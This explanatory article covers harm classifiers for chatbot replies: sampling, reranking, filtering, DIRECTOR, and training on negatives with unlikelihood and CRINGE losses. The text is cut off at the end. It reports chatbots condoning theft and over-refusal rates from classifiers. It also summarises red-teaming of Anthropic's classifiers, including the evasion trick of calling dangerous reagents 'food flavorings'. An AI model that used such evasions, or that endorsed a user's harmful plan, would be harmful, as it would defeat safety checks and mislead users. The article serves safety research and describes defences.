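# Reranking chatbot replies with a harm classifier, and learning from the replies it marks as harmful

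## What are harm classifiers, candidate replies and negatives?

A chatbot built on a language model can generate several replies to the same message, called candidate replies, before sending one. A harm classifier is a separate model that scores each candidate for how harmful or how acceptable it is. Developers can use these scores to choose which candidate the user sees. They can also collect the candidates that score badly and train the chatbot to produce text like them less often. A reply used this way in training is called a negative.

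Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay in March 2016 because it was producing offensive language. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) names one of three hazards of conversational systems after Tay. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), most production systems now have guard models, which are classifiers that check both the user's request and the model's answer.

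### One message, four replies

Suppose a shopper tells a chatbot that he will keep the money if a clerk gives him twenty dollars too much in change. Das and Srihari (2024), in *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, gave a message like this to COSMO-3B, a small dialogue model. It replied "That's a good idea" and then immediately recommended honesty. The table builds on that reply, but the other wording and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

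| Candidate reply | Chance of appearing, among these four | Toxicity score | Prosociality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving: "That's a good idea. Enjoy the extra cash!" | 50% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Evasive: "Ha, lucky day. Which shop was it?" | 30% | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Honest: "I'd give it back. The clerk may have to cover the gap." | 15% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Insulting: "Only a pathetic thief would do that." | 5% | 0.91 | 0.30 |

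The toxicity score estimates the probability that a text is abusive, hateful or offensive. The prosociality score estimates the probability that a reply respects social norms.

### How a model produces several candidates

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

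$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(s_{x_t})}{\sum_{x' \in V} \exp(s_{x'})}$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the conversation and the reply so far, $V$ is the vocabulary and $s$ is a logit. Suppose the reply so far is "That's a" and only three tokens could follow: "good", "bad" and "strange", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A single token can determine the moral judgment a reply expresses. After Das and Srihari retrained COSMO-3B, its answer to the shopper was the same except that "bad" replaced "good".

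The probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities, as *A Simple, Fast Diverse Decoding Algorithm for Neural Generation* (2016) describes for dialogue. For example, a reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a thousand. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with length, so programs can't check them all and use shortcuts instead.

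Random sampling is the simplest method. The program draws each token according to its probability, so a second run will usually give a different reply. Drawing from the full distribution occasionally picks a very improbable token, which makes the text incoherent. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to exclude such tokens. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to more than a chosen limit, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With a limit of 0.9, it keeps "good" and "bad", whose probabilities sum to 0.91, and removes "strange". The rescaled probabilities are 0.73 for "good" and 0.27 for "bad".

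Beam search is deterministic. It keeps a fixed number $B$ of partial replies, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and retains the $B$ most probable results. With four beams and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it compares 200,000 extensions at every step. This suits translation, where the input largely determines the output. In open conversation, maximizing probability tends to produce bland or repetitive text. The beams also tend to share the same beginning, so the final replies differ only slightly. For the shopper, all four could be versions of "That's a good idea", leaving the classifier no honest reply to choose.

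Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Diverse Beam Search*, dealt with this by splitting the beams into groups. The first group runs ordinary beam search. Every later group adds a bonus for differing from the groups before it:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \, \Delta(y, \text{earlier groups})$$

The term $\Delta$ measures dissimilarity. In one version, it penalizes a token in proportion to how often earlier groups chose it at the same position. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly repetition is penalized. Values between 0.2 and 0.8 worked for most tasks, and much higher ones produced ungrammatical text. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested the method on image captions, translation and questions about images. It produced more varied lists, but these tests don't show whether the lists contain safer replies.

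### What a score and a threshold mean

To train a harm classifier, developers collect texts, label each one, and adjust the model until its output matches the labels. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by humans and many synthetic. The Qwen team's safety-trained models rarely wrote anything unsafe, so the team took unsafe replies from base models, which have not had safety training. The team also paired harmful and harmless questions with similar wording, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. It labelled the unlabelled texts by combining votes from several language models, with a small human-labelled set as a reference.

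A label depends on the question the annotator was asked. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, was for years the standard tool for measuring toxicity. It closes on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the instructions let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition alone, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the published one. Language models can also act as annotators, and the answers they can choose from vary. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) includes one instruction with grades from "very toxic" to "not toxic" and a "hard to say" option, and another that allows only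 yes or no.

Once trained, a typical classifier produces one logit per class, and softmax again turns logits into a score. The prosociality score that Das and Srihari use has two classes, social and unsocial:

$$P(\text{social}) = \frac{\exp(l_s)}{\exp(l_s) + \exp(l_u)}$$

Equal logits give a score of 0.5, and a social logit of 2 against an unsocial logit of 0 gives 0.88. A score of 0.88 means that 88 in 100 replies like this one are acceptable only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Perspective's scores are not calibrated in this way, because Jigsaw normalized them on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, a mix not found in any real forum. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.14 for Qwen3Guard and 0.09 for its own model. It is safer to use scores to rank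 texts than to treat them as literal probabilities.

A threshold turns the score into a decision. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language models, refuses a user's request when its unsafe score is at least 0.43. A second setting lowers the threshold to 0.35 to catch more harmful requests, so a request that scores 0.40 is refused only under the second setting. A threshold works the same way for replies. One that is too lenient lets harmful replies through (false acceptances), and one that is too strict blocks harmless replies (false alarms).

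No single classifier setting suits every policy. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. The largest version was scored in both modes using F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. On Aegis, a benchmark of user requests, it scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. OpenAI's moderation benchmark has a different threshold for harm, and there the strict mode did worse, scoring 68.8 against 81.3 for the loose mode.

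### Toxicity and prosociality

The approving reply to the shopper is cheerful and polite, with no insult, slur or threat, so a toxicity score of 0.02 is correct. But it endorses keeping someone else's money. *ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) takes the term "prosocial" from social psychology, where it means benefiting other people or society, including by following social norms. The approving reply is not prosocial in this sense. The insulting reply condemns the theft, but in abusive terms.

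Chatbots often go along with harmful remarks that they would not have made themselves. Dinan and colleagues call this the yea-sayer effect. Kim and colleagues tested three language models with a remark whose speaker had seen someone overdose and told nobody, and all three condoned what the speaker did. Kim and colleagues attribute this to training on conversations in which people mostly agree with each other.

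Detecting it takes context. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but offensive as a reply to a hateful statement. Lenin and colleagues give the example of "Sure, here is the recipe". Whether that is dangerous depends entirely on what the user asked for, and their classifier reads the request along with the reply. Perspective scores a text in isolation, so it gives "That's a good idea" the same score whether the user proposed a theft or a picnic. Recent harm classifiers also cover much more than toxicity. Qwen3Guard's policy, for example, lists guidance on stealing among its harms. Applauding a theft is not quite guidance, though, and would probably have to fall under the policy's catch-all category for unethical content.

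### ProsocialDialog and its labels

To train a prosociality classifier, researchers need examples of people behaving badly in conversation and of decent answers to them. ProsocialDialog is the main public source. Kim and colleagues started from short descriptions of wrongdoing and prejudice in three existing datasets. The language model GPT-3 played the problematic speaker, so people didn't have to write those lines. Crowdworkers wrote the answers and were told to show empathy and suggest something better to do. In the example dialogues, the person answering usually began with a question instead of a rebuke.

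Each answer is based on a rule of thumb, a short statement of a social norm. One dialogue begins with a plan to set off a fire alarm as a prank, and its rule is that pulling a fire alarm when there is no fire is wrong. The dataset holds 58,137 dialogues with 331,362 utterances and about 160,000 distinct rules of thumb. It also has 497,043 safety labels, because three workers judged each of the problematic speaker's turns, which make up half the utterances.

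Each worker chose "casual", "needs caution" or "needs intervention". The last covers emergencies and other situations that need a human to step in, such as medical trouble or a threat of violence. Kim and colleagues turned each set of three votes into one of five final labels, which preserve disagreement that a majority vote would hide. The shares in the table come from an earlier draft of their paper.

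| Final label | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | Three for casual | 17% |
| Possibly needs caution | One for caution, two for casual | 13% |
| Probably needs caution | Two for caution, one for casual | 15% |
| Needs caution | Three for caution | 42% |
| Needs intervention | At least one for intervention | 13% |

The three grades of caution therefore depend on the number of votes, not on how bad the behaviour is. The intervention label is deliberately sensitive, and its share would fall to 6% under a majority vote. Workers also gave a reason for each label. One wrote that a speaker who wanted to take his roommate's car because his own was old had no good reason for borrowing it and disappearing. All the workers lived in the United States or Canada, so the norms are North American.

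The scheme's labels describe the problematic speaker's side of the conversation and what kind of response it calls for, but they do not grade the crowdworkers' replies. Anyone who applies a classifier trained on these labels to a chatbot's replies, as Das and Srihari do, assumes that signs of trouble in a user's message are also signs of trouble in an answer.

### Filtering, reranking and choosing negatives

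The chatbot's reply depends on how a developer uses the four candidates' scores. Filtering discards candidates that fail a threshold. A toxicity filter set at 0.5 removes the insulting reply and keeps the other three. If the chatbot then sends the most probable of those three, it tells the shopper that his plan is a good idea. If a filter removes every candidate, the chatbot needs a stock answer, such as an offer to change the subject. Kim and colleagues object that stock answers disrupt the conversation and can shut down harmless talk about gender or race.

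Reranking sorts the candidates by score and uses that order to choose a reply. With the prosociality score, the honest reply ranks first, even though the model would produce it only 15% of the time. Drawing $N$ candidates and sending the one with the highest score is called best-of-$N$, and here $N$ is four. Filtering and reranking both happen at inference, while the chatbot is in use, and neither changes the model, so it is just as likely to approve when the next shopper brings the same plan.

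Training changes the model itself. Developers can use a classifier's scores to choose the negatives, for example every candidate with a prosociality score below 0.4, which includes the approving and the insulting replies. They can also use the scores to rank the candidates, so that the model learns to prefer honest replies to evasive ones and evasive replies to approving ones. *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) uses a classifier to label the chatbot's own replies as positive or negative, then trains the chatbot on the labeled replies. Negatives like these, which come from the model being trained, are on-policy. Off-policy negatives come from any other source, such as an unsafe generator, a separate model trained to write harmful replies.

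The approving reply would be a hard negative, because the model already gives it a high probability, which training can reduce a lot. The insulting reply is worse in tone but appears only one time in twenty. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found that plausible near-misses were much more effective in training than other negatives, but its evidence is about correct and incorrect answers, not conduct in conversation.

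### Why ordinary training contains no negatives

Language models first learn by predicting the next token in a large body of text. The training loss for each token is $-\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, which falls as the model gives that token a higher probability. This trains the model to imitate all of the text, including insults from web forums as much as kind answers. Fine-tuning uses the same loss on good conversations. Because probabilities must add up to one, raising the probability of the honest reply lowers that of other replies, harmless and harmful alike. If the training set contains only the honest reply, it doesn't distinguish the approving reply from the evasive one.

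*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats ordinary fine-tuning as training without the negatives, or bad examples. It notes that leaving them out keeps training stable, whereas using them carelessly can ruin a model. But without them, the model stays closer to the source of its examples and improves less before it needs new ones.

Leaving the bad text in the training data with a warning attached doesn't help either. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) fine-tuned models on insecure code surrounded by notices not to use it. The models then produced such code at rates statistically indistinguishable from those of models trained on the code without warnings. Under the ordinary loss, the warning is just more text that comes before the code. For a reply to work as a negative, the training objective needs an added term that lowers the reply's probability or ranks it below a better one.

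## How does a harm score pick the reply that is sent?

In the simplest design, the chatbot writes one reply, a classifier scores it, and the system sends a stock reply instead if the score is bad. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) tested this on BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*. Their classifier checked the user's message and BlenderBot's draft. If it flagged either one, BlenderBot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested a random topic from a list of 1,087 safe ones.

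In one test conversation, which resembles the shopper's, the user describes going to the park to take people's things while they aren't looking. BlenderBot on its own answered "That sounds like a lot of fun". With the classifier, it offered to talk about Cheetos, which neither condones nor discourages the theft.

### Testing the safety layer on people who try to break it

Most earlier classifiers had learned from single comments written by people. Xu and colleagues wanted examples of unsafe chatbot replies, so they paid crowdworkers to provoke several chatbots over 14-turn conversations and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. The resulting dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, has 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages. About 40% of the messages are offensive, and chatbots wrote a third of those. Workers often began with profanity, which existing classifiers catch easily. When the researchers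 suggested asking open questions about sensitive topics instead, the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages and the chatbots wrote more.

Xu and colleagues then trained a classifier on these conversations together with older data. They tested each system on 180 further conversations of the same kind, and three people judged the safety of its next reply. They also counted how often each system changed the subject in ordinary, friendly chat.

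| System | Safe replies under provocation | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot alone | 55.0% | – |
| With an older classifier | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| With a new classifier, no adversarial conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% |
| With the classifier trained on adversarial conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus a sensitive-topic classifier | 96.6% | 4.8% |

Better training data therefore reduced both kinds of error. The adversarially trained classifier didn't noticeably make conversations worse. When people compared whole chats, 47% preferred the version with this classifier and 53% preferred plain BlenderBot, a difference that could be due to chance. A classifier that detected only sensitive topics, such as politics or medical advice, made the chatbot change the subject in 8% of ordinary replies, and people preferred plain BlenderBot to that version by 63% to 37%.

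The 94.4% is probably too high, because the training and test conversations came from the same exercise, and a change of subject counts as safe even when the user needed a real answer. Still, the classifier did much better than a list of banned words. When BlenderBot was barred from using listed words, it still produced offensive replies with permitted ones, and the share of its replies that an automatic classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another.

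A gentler option is to rewrite the harmful reply. In *SAFECONV*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained a model to do this on Chinese social media conversations. In one example, a user wants to punch Bill for eating his donut, and the chatbot calls the user a fool before advising against it. The rewritten reply calls him too impulsive and keeps the advice, whereas a stock reply would have suggested talking about cats. Either remedy only helps when the classifier flags the unsafe reply. Their classifier caught 72% of unsafe replies, and 78% of the replies it flagged were unsafe. It caught only 59% of unsafe replies in conversations from a more carefully cleaned source, where the harm was less explicit.

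### Filtering first, then ranking by quality

A chatbot that writes several candidates doesn't need a stock reply whenever one of them is bad. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe an early Google chatbot that discarded every candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

$$\text{quality} = 3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

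A sensible reply fits the conversation and doesn't contradict it. A specific reply wouldn't fit many other conversations. "Me too" is a sensible answer to "I love Eurovision" but not a specific one. The last two terms help keep dull replies from ranking first. A program that can only reply "I don't know" or "Ok" scores 70% on sensibleness alone.

LaMDA used one model to write and score replies. Google trained it on replies followed by the name of a quality, such as safety, and a rating, so after writing a candidate it could predict the rating by processing a few more tokens. Crowdworkers provided the safety ratings by judging replies in 8,000 conversations. Some conversations were natural, some touched on sensitive topics, and in others people attacked the model.

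Suppose the shopper's approving reply has a quality of 3.75, the honest one 3.70 and the evasive one 3.50. If the safety filter measures toxicity, the approving reply passes and is sent because it has the highest quality. If the filter instead requires a prosociality score of at least 0.4, the approving reply fails and the honest one is sent. Only quality matters among the replies that pass, so the evasive reply, with a prosociality score of 0.45, would have beaten the honest one, with 0.95, if it had been slightly more interesting.

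Thoppilan and colleagues report significant gains in safety, but we can't attribute all of them to the filter, because the researchers also used the same scores to select 800,000 good turns from 2.5 million turns of dialogue and trained LaMDA on them.

### Adding the harm score to the ranking

Instead of a threshold, a developer can add the classifier's score to the ranking, with a weight $\gamma$ that sets how much it counts:

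$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \gamma \log P(\text{acceptable} \mid x, y)$$

This ranks candidates by the reply's probability multiplied by its acceptability score raised to the power $\gamma$. With the shopper's four candidates and their prosociality scores, the choice of $\gamma$ changes which reply he sees:

| $\gamma$ | Approving | Evasive | Honest | Insulting | Reply sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
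| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 | Approving |
| 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.201 | 0.146 | 0.027 | Evasive |
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.015 | Honest |

As $\gamma$ grows, the model's own preference matters less, and the method approaches reranking by the classifier alone. But without a threshold, the method always sends one of the candidates, even if all of them are harmful.

### Scoring every token

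All of these designs choose among finished replies, which limits what they can fix. In *Am I Me or You?*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) tested this approach in a fantasy role-playing game, where chatbots kept confusing their own character with their partner's. Reranking the finished beams with a classifier reduced such mistakes only from 6.5% of replies to 5.6%. Shuster and colleagues explain that the final beams are similar, so there may be no good candidate to choose.

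The alternative is to apply the classifier while the model is still writing. FUDGE, a method from 2021, takes the most probable next tokens, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each one is to lead to an acceptable reply, and multiplies the two probabilities. In the earlier example, "good", "bad" and "strange" could follow "That's a" with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the classifier puts the chance of an acceptable reply at 0.1 after "good", 0.9 after "bad" and 0.5 after "strange". After multiplying and rescaling, "good" falls to 0.20 and "bad" rises to 0.66, which makes "bad" the most likely next word.

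Checking every possible token takes a lot of computation. With ten possible tokens at each of 20 positions, the classifier has to make 200 judgments for a single reply, where a reranker makes one. Shuster and colleagues designed PACER to avoid most of that computation by checking only some positions, for example 5% of them. PACER then reranks the finished beams. In the role-playing game, it cut mistaken identities to 4.3%.

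Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, removed the separate classifier. DIRECTOR is a language model with two output layers, or heads, on one shared network. One head predicts the next token as usual. The other gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of belonging to an acceptable reply, all in a single step. The model combines them as

$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\,P_{\text{class}}(y_t = c)^{\gamma}$$

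where $c$ is the acceptable class and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training alternates between ordinary text, which teaches the first head, and text labeled safe or unsafe, which teaches the second. Both kinds of training also adjust the shared network. Arora and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 5 when generating safe replies. In the example above, that would give "bad" a probability of 0.98 and practically rule out "good".

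### Five methods on toxic prompts

Arora and colleagues compared the methods by having chatbots reply to abusive comments from Wikipedia discussions. Their baseline was a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot that had been trained on Reddit and tended to answer abuse with abuse. They repeated the test with a 3-billion-parameter version. A classifier judged the safety of all the replies. The last column is a rough check that the chatbot can still hold an ordinary conversation, measured by word overlap between its replies and human ones.

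| Method | Safe replies, smaller model | Safe replies, larger model | Seconds per reply, smaller model | Word overlap, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.7% | 56.1% | 0.228 | 0.159 |
| Reranking finished replies | 74.6% | 66.6% | 0.247 | 0.153 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 59.8% | 1.988 | 0.154 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 71.4% | 3.726 | 0.155 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 86.2% | 0.316 | 0.156 |

Reranking improved safety and took almost no extra time. FUDGE hardly improved safety and was nearly nine times slower than the baseline. PACER was meant to be faster but was slower still, and it beat plain reranking only with the larger model. DIRECTOR was far safer than the others and somewhat slower than the baseline. An extra training term raised DIRECTOR's score with the smaller model to 93.3%. Labeled text trains the classifier head only on the tokens that occur in it, so the extra term pulls the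 head's outputs for all other tokens toward 0.5.

FUDGE also applies the classifier at every token, so that alone is not enough. Training the shared network on the labels mattered a great deal. When Arora and colleagues froze the network and trained only the classifier head, safety fell to 77.5%, close to the score for plain reranking.

People also found DIRECTOR's replies safer than the baseline's. On 150 of the toxic prompts, they judged 107 of DIRECTOR's replies (71%) safe, against 54 of the baseline's (36%). They preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the baseline's 17 times, with 66 ties. The classifier's safety rates were much higher, at 90.3% and 60.7%, so it evidently accepted many replies that people considered unsafe. People did not rate the reranked replies, so their true safety rate is unknown.

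DIRECTOR's safer replies also tended to be apologetic and sometimes had little to do with the prompt. The word-overlap column can't show this because its scores come from friendly conversations.

### When no candidate is safe

The reranking result looks surprisingly poor. About 40% of the baseline's replies were unsafe. If a chatbot drew ten independent candidates, each unsafe with probability 0.4, the chance that all ten were unsafe would be

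$$0.4^{10} \approx 0.0001$$

or about once in 10,000 prompts. A perfect reranker would find a safe reply every other time. Yet reranking left 25.4% of replies unsafe, about one in four.

Ten beams is an assumption, because Arora and colleagues don't state how many they used, but Xu and colleagues used ten for their own BlenderBot. The number hardly matters, because even four independent candidates would all be unsafe in only 2.6% of cases. For a quarter of replies to remain unsafe, the reranker would need to have only about one and a half independent candidates.

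One reason reranking can fail is that beams resemble each other. If all ten candidates are variants of the same insult, there is no safe reply to pick. If every pool were either all safe or all unsafe, the unsafe rate would stay at 40%.

The other reason is that some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose a quarter of the prompts always provoke an unsafe reply, and the rest do so with probability 0.2. The average is still 40%:

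$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.4$$

But now all ten candidates are unsafe in a quarter of cases, even if the chatbot draws them independently. The hard prompts can be a little less extreme if the beams are also similar. The published averages can't separate the effect of hard prompts from that of similar beams, which would require the scores of all the candidates for each prompt. The difference matters in practice because more varied sampling can fix similar beams but not a prompt to which the model almost always replies badly.

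Classifier error is a third possible cause, since a reranker may choose a harmful reply that it mistakes for a safe one, but it probably explains little of the 25.4%. Arora and colleagues call the judging classifier independent in their main text, but state in their appendix that the reranker used the same model. If the reranker chose by that model's score alone, a reply failed the judge only when every other candidate in its pool would have failed too. Harmful replies that the classifier mistook for safe would then be counted among the 74.6% that passed. Xu and colleagues had warned that a system graded by its own filter looks perfect, so they recommend human judges.

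If every candidate is harmful, a threshold with a stock reply at least prevents the chatbot from sending the least harmful one. The alternative is to make the model produce different candidates, for example by training it on negatives. *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety* (Meade, Gella and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs no training. It places ten conversations with exemplary replies before the user's message, chosen for their similarity to it. On ProsocialDialog, human judges rated a 30-billion-parameter model's replies more prosocial with these examples in 71% of comparisons and less prosocial in 9%. They rated the replies more engaging with the examples in 35% of comparisons and less engaging in 46%, but on a second set of provocative messages the examples improved both qualities.

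Meade and colleagues chose this method partly because filters adapt slowly. When a new kind of harmful message appears, developers must collect examples and retrain the classifier, whereas a new demonstration works immediately.

### Output classifiers in current assistants

The output classifiers that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described use the first design and block a reply instead of choosing among several. Assistants usually display text as the model writes it, but a reranker would have to wait for several finished replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, therefore trained a classifier that predicts after every token whether the whole reply will be harmful. The system stops the reply when the score passes a threshold. A separate classifier checks the user's message.

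These classifiers are meant to catch detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, not replies such as a cheerful answer to a dishonest shopper. A language model generates their training examples from a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The permitted kinds, such as high-school chemistry, are included to limit false alarms.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Nobody got it to answer all ten test questions in an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts. One apparent success came from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. But this version refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which made it unusable.

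An improved version, trained only on chemical weapons, blocked 95% of simulated attacks, while Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. It refused about 19 more of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The version also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Later attacks exploited the fact that the output classifier checked the reply without the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers told Claude to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", so that the answer looked like cooking advice. Their new classifier evaluates the request and the reply together. They then reduced the computation needed by adding a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe,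 a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a full classifier's score.

Labels that describe whole replies cause a problem when training any classifier to judge unfinished text, including the version of FUDGE that Arora and colleagues tested. A harmful reply and a harmless one may begin with the same words. If the two are equally common, ordinary training pushes the score for that shared beginning toward 0.5, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues solved this by giving most weight in training to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm. A harmless opening then adds little to the training loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not stop a reply.

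| System | Computing cost, oldest = 100 | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that its final system adds roughly 1% compute overhead for Claude Opus 4. The system refused one query in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic.

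Anthropic reports an 87% drop in false alarms from the original 0.38%, but most of that drop came before the new architecture. The rebuilt version of the older design in the table already refused only 0.073% of queries. The two intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

The breach rates also rest on few cases. Attackers found one serious breach of the final system in about 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the oldest system's rate, and about two at the rate of the two-stage system, which used two ordinary classifiers. This suggests that the final system improves on the oldest one but can't establish that it improves on the two-stage system. Nobody found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,700 hours. Experts working outside the bounty program did find some for its predecessor, with considerable effort and automated tools.

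## How can a model learn from replies marked as harmful?

Training on harmful replies can change the candidates that a reranker chooses from. Researchers do this by adding a term to the training loss for replies marked as harmful. Two such terms, unlikelihood and CRINGE, work one token at a time.

### Unlikelihood training

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences it wrote were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Their loss penalizes a token $x_t^-$ that the model shouldn't produce:

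$$\mathcal{L}_{UL} = -\log\left(1 - p(x_t^- \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

The loss is zero when the token has no probability and grows without limit as the probability approaches one. In safety training, developers apply it to every token of a harmful reply and apply the ordinary loss to every token of a good reply. A weight $\alpha$ sets how much the harmful replies count:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{UL}$$

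The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit shows how hard training pushes that logit. A positive slope means that training lowers the logit, and a negative slope means that training raises it. Let $p$ be the probability of the negative token and $s^-$ its logit. The loss changes with $p$ at a rate of $1/(1-p)$, and under softmax $p$ changes with $s^-$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

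$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s^-} = \frac{1}{1-p} \cdot p(1-p) = p$$

So the push on a negative token equals the probability the model gives it. Every other token $j$, with probability $p_j$, gets a push upward:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{UL}}{\partial s_j} = -\,p_j\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The other tokens' probabilities add up to $1-p$, so these slopes add up to $-p$. Together, the upward pushes are as large as the downward push, and the tokens that were already most likely get the largest upward pushes.

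In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) worry about the factor $p/(1-p)$, which reaches 99 when $p$ is 0.99, and recommend a very small $\alpha$, such as 0.0001. But when $p$ is 0.99, the other tokens share a probability of only 0.01, so the sizes of their slopes add up to 99 × 0.01, or 0.99. No logit's slope can exceed 1 in size, even though the loss has no upper limit.

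### The CRINGE loss

Unlikelihood doesn't determine which token should replace the bad one. This mattered less for Welleck and colleagues because they trained on human text, so they knew the correct token at each position. The ordinary loss raised that token's probability and pushed the others down. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the remaining tokens became more likely only when the bad token's probability was above one half. A harmful reply usually comes without a corrected version, so nothing pushes down the probabilities of the other tokens.

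Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, also worked on repetition. Their loss compares each repeated token directly with the correct one and leaves all other logits alone, but it too requires the correct token. Adolphs and colleagues removed that requirement by taking a substitute from the model's own predictions. CRINGE lists the model's $k$ most probable tokens, leaving out the negative one, and samples one of them according to its probability. If $s^+$ is the logit of the sampled token, the loss is

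$$\mathcal{L}_{CR} = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+)}{\exp(s^+) + \exp(s^-)} = \log\left(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\right)$$

This is the ordinary loss for a vocabulary of two tokens in which the sampled one is correct. Its slope with respect to the negative token's logit is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CR}}{\partial s^-} = \frac{\exp(s^- - s^+)}{1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)} = \sigma(s^- - s^+) = \frac{p^-}{p^- + p^+}$$

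Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the two tokens' probabilities. The sampled token's logit gets an equal push upward, and all other logits have a slope of zero.

Suppose a developer marks "That's a good idea", a reply to the dishonest shopper, as a negative example. After "That's a", the tokens "good", "bad" and "strange" have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the probabilities after one training step that moves each logit by exactly its slope. Real training moves the logits less directly, by adjusting the network's weights.

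| Next token | Before | After unlikelihood | After CRINGE, if it samples "bad" | After CRINGE, if it samples "strange" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| bad | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| strange | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.29 |

When CRINGE samples "bad", it does what the developer would want, and the probability of "strange" hardly changes. But it samples "strange" 27% of the time, and when it does, the probability of "strange" triples. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model is good enough to supply reasonable alternatives. If a chatbot answers abuse with abuse, its alternatives to an insult may be other insults.

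### Why a reply the model would never give has little effect

Compare a negative token that the model gives a probability of 0.3 with one that it gives 0.001. Under unlikelihood the slopes are 0.3 and 0.001, so the likely token gets a push 300 times as strong. Under CRINGE, if the sampled alternative has a probability of 0.2, the slopes are

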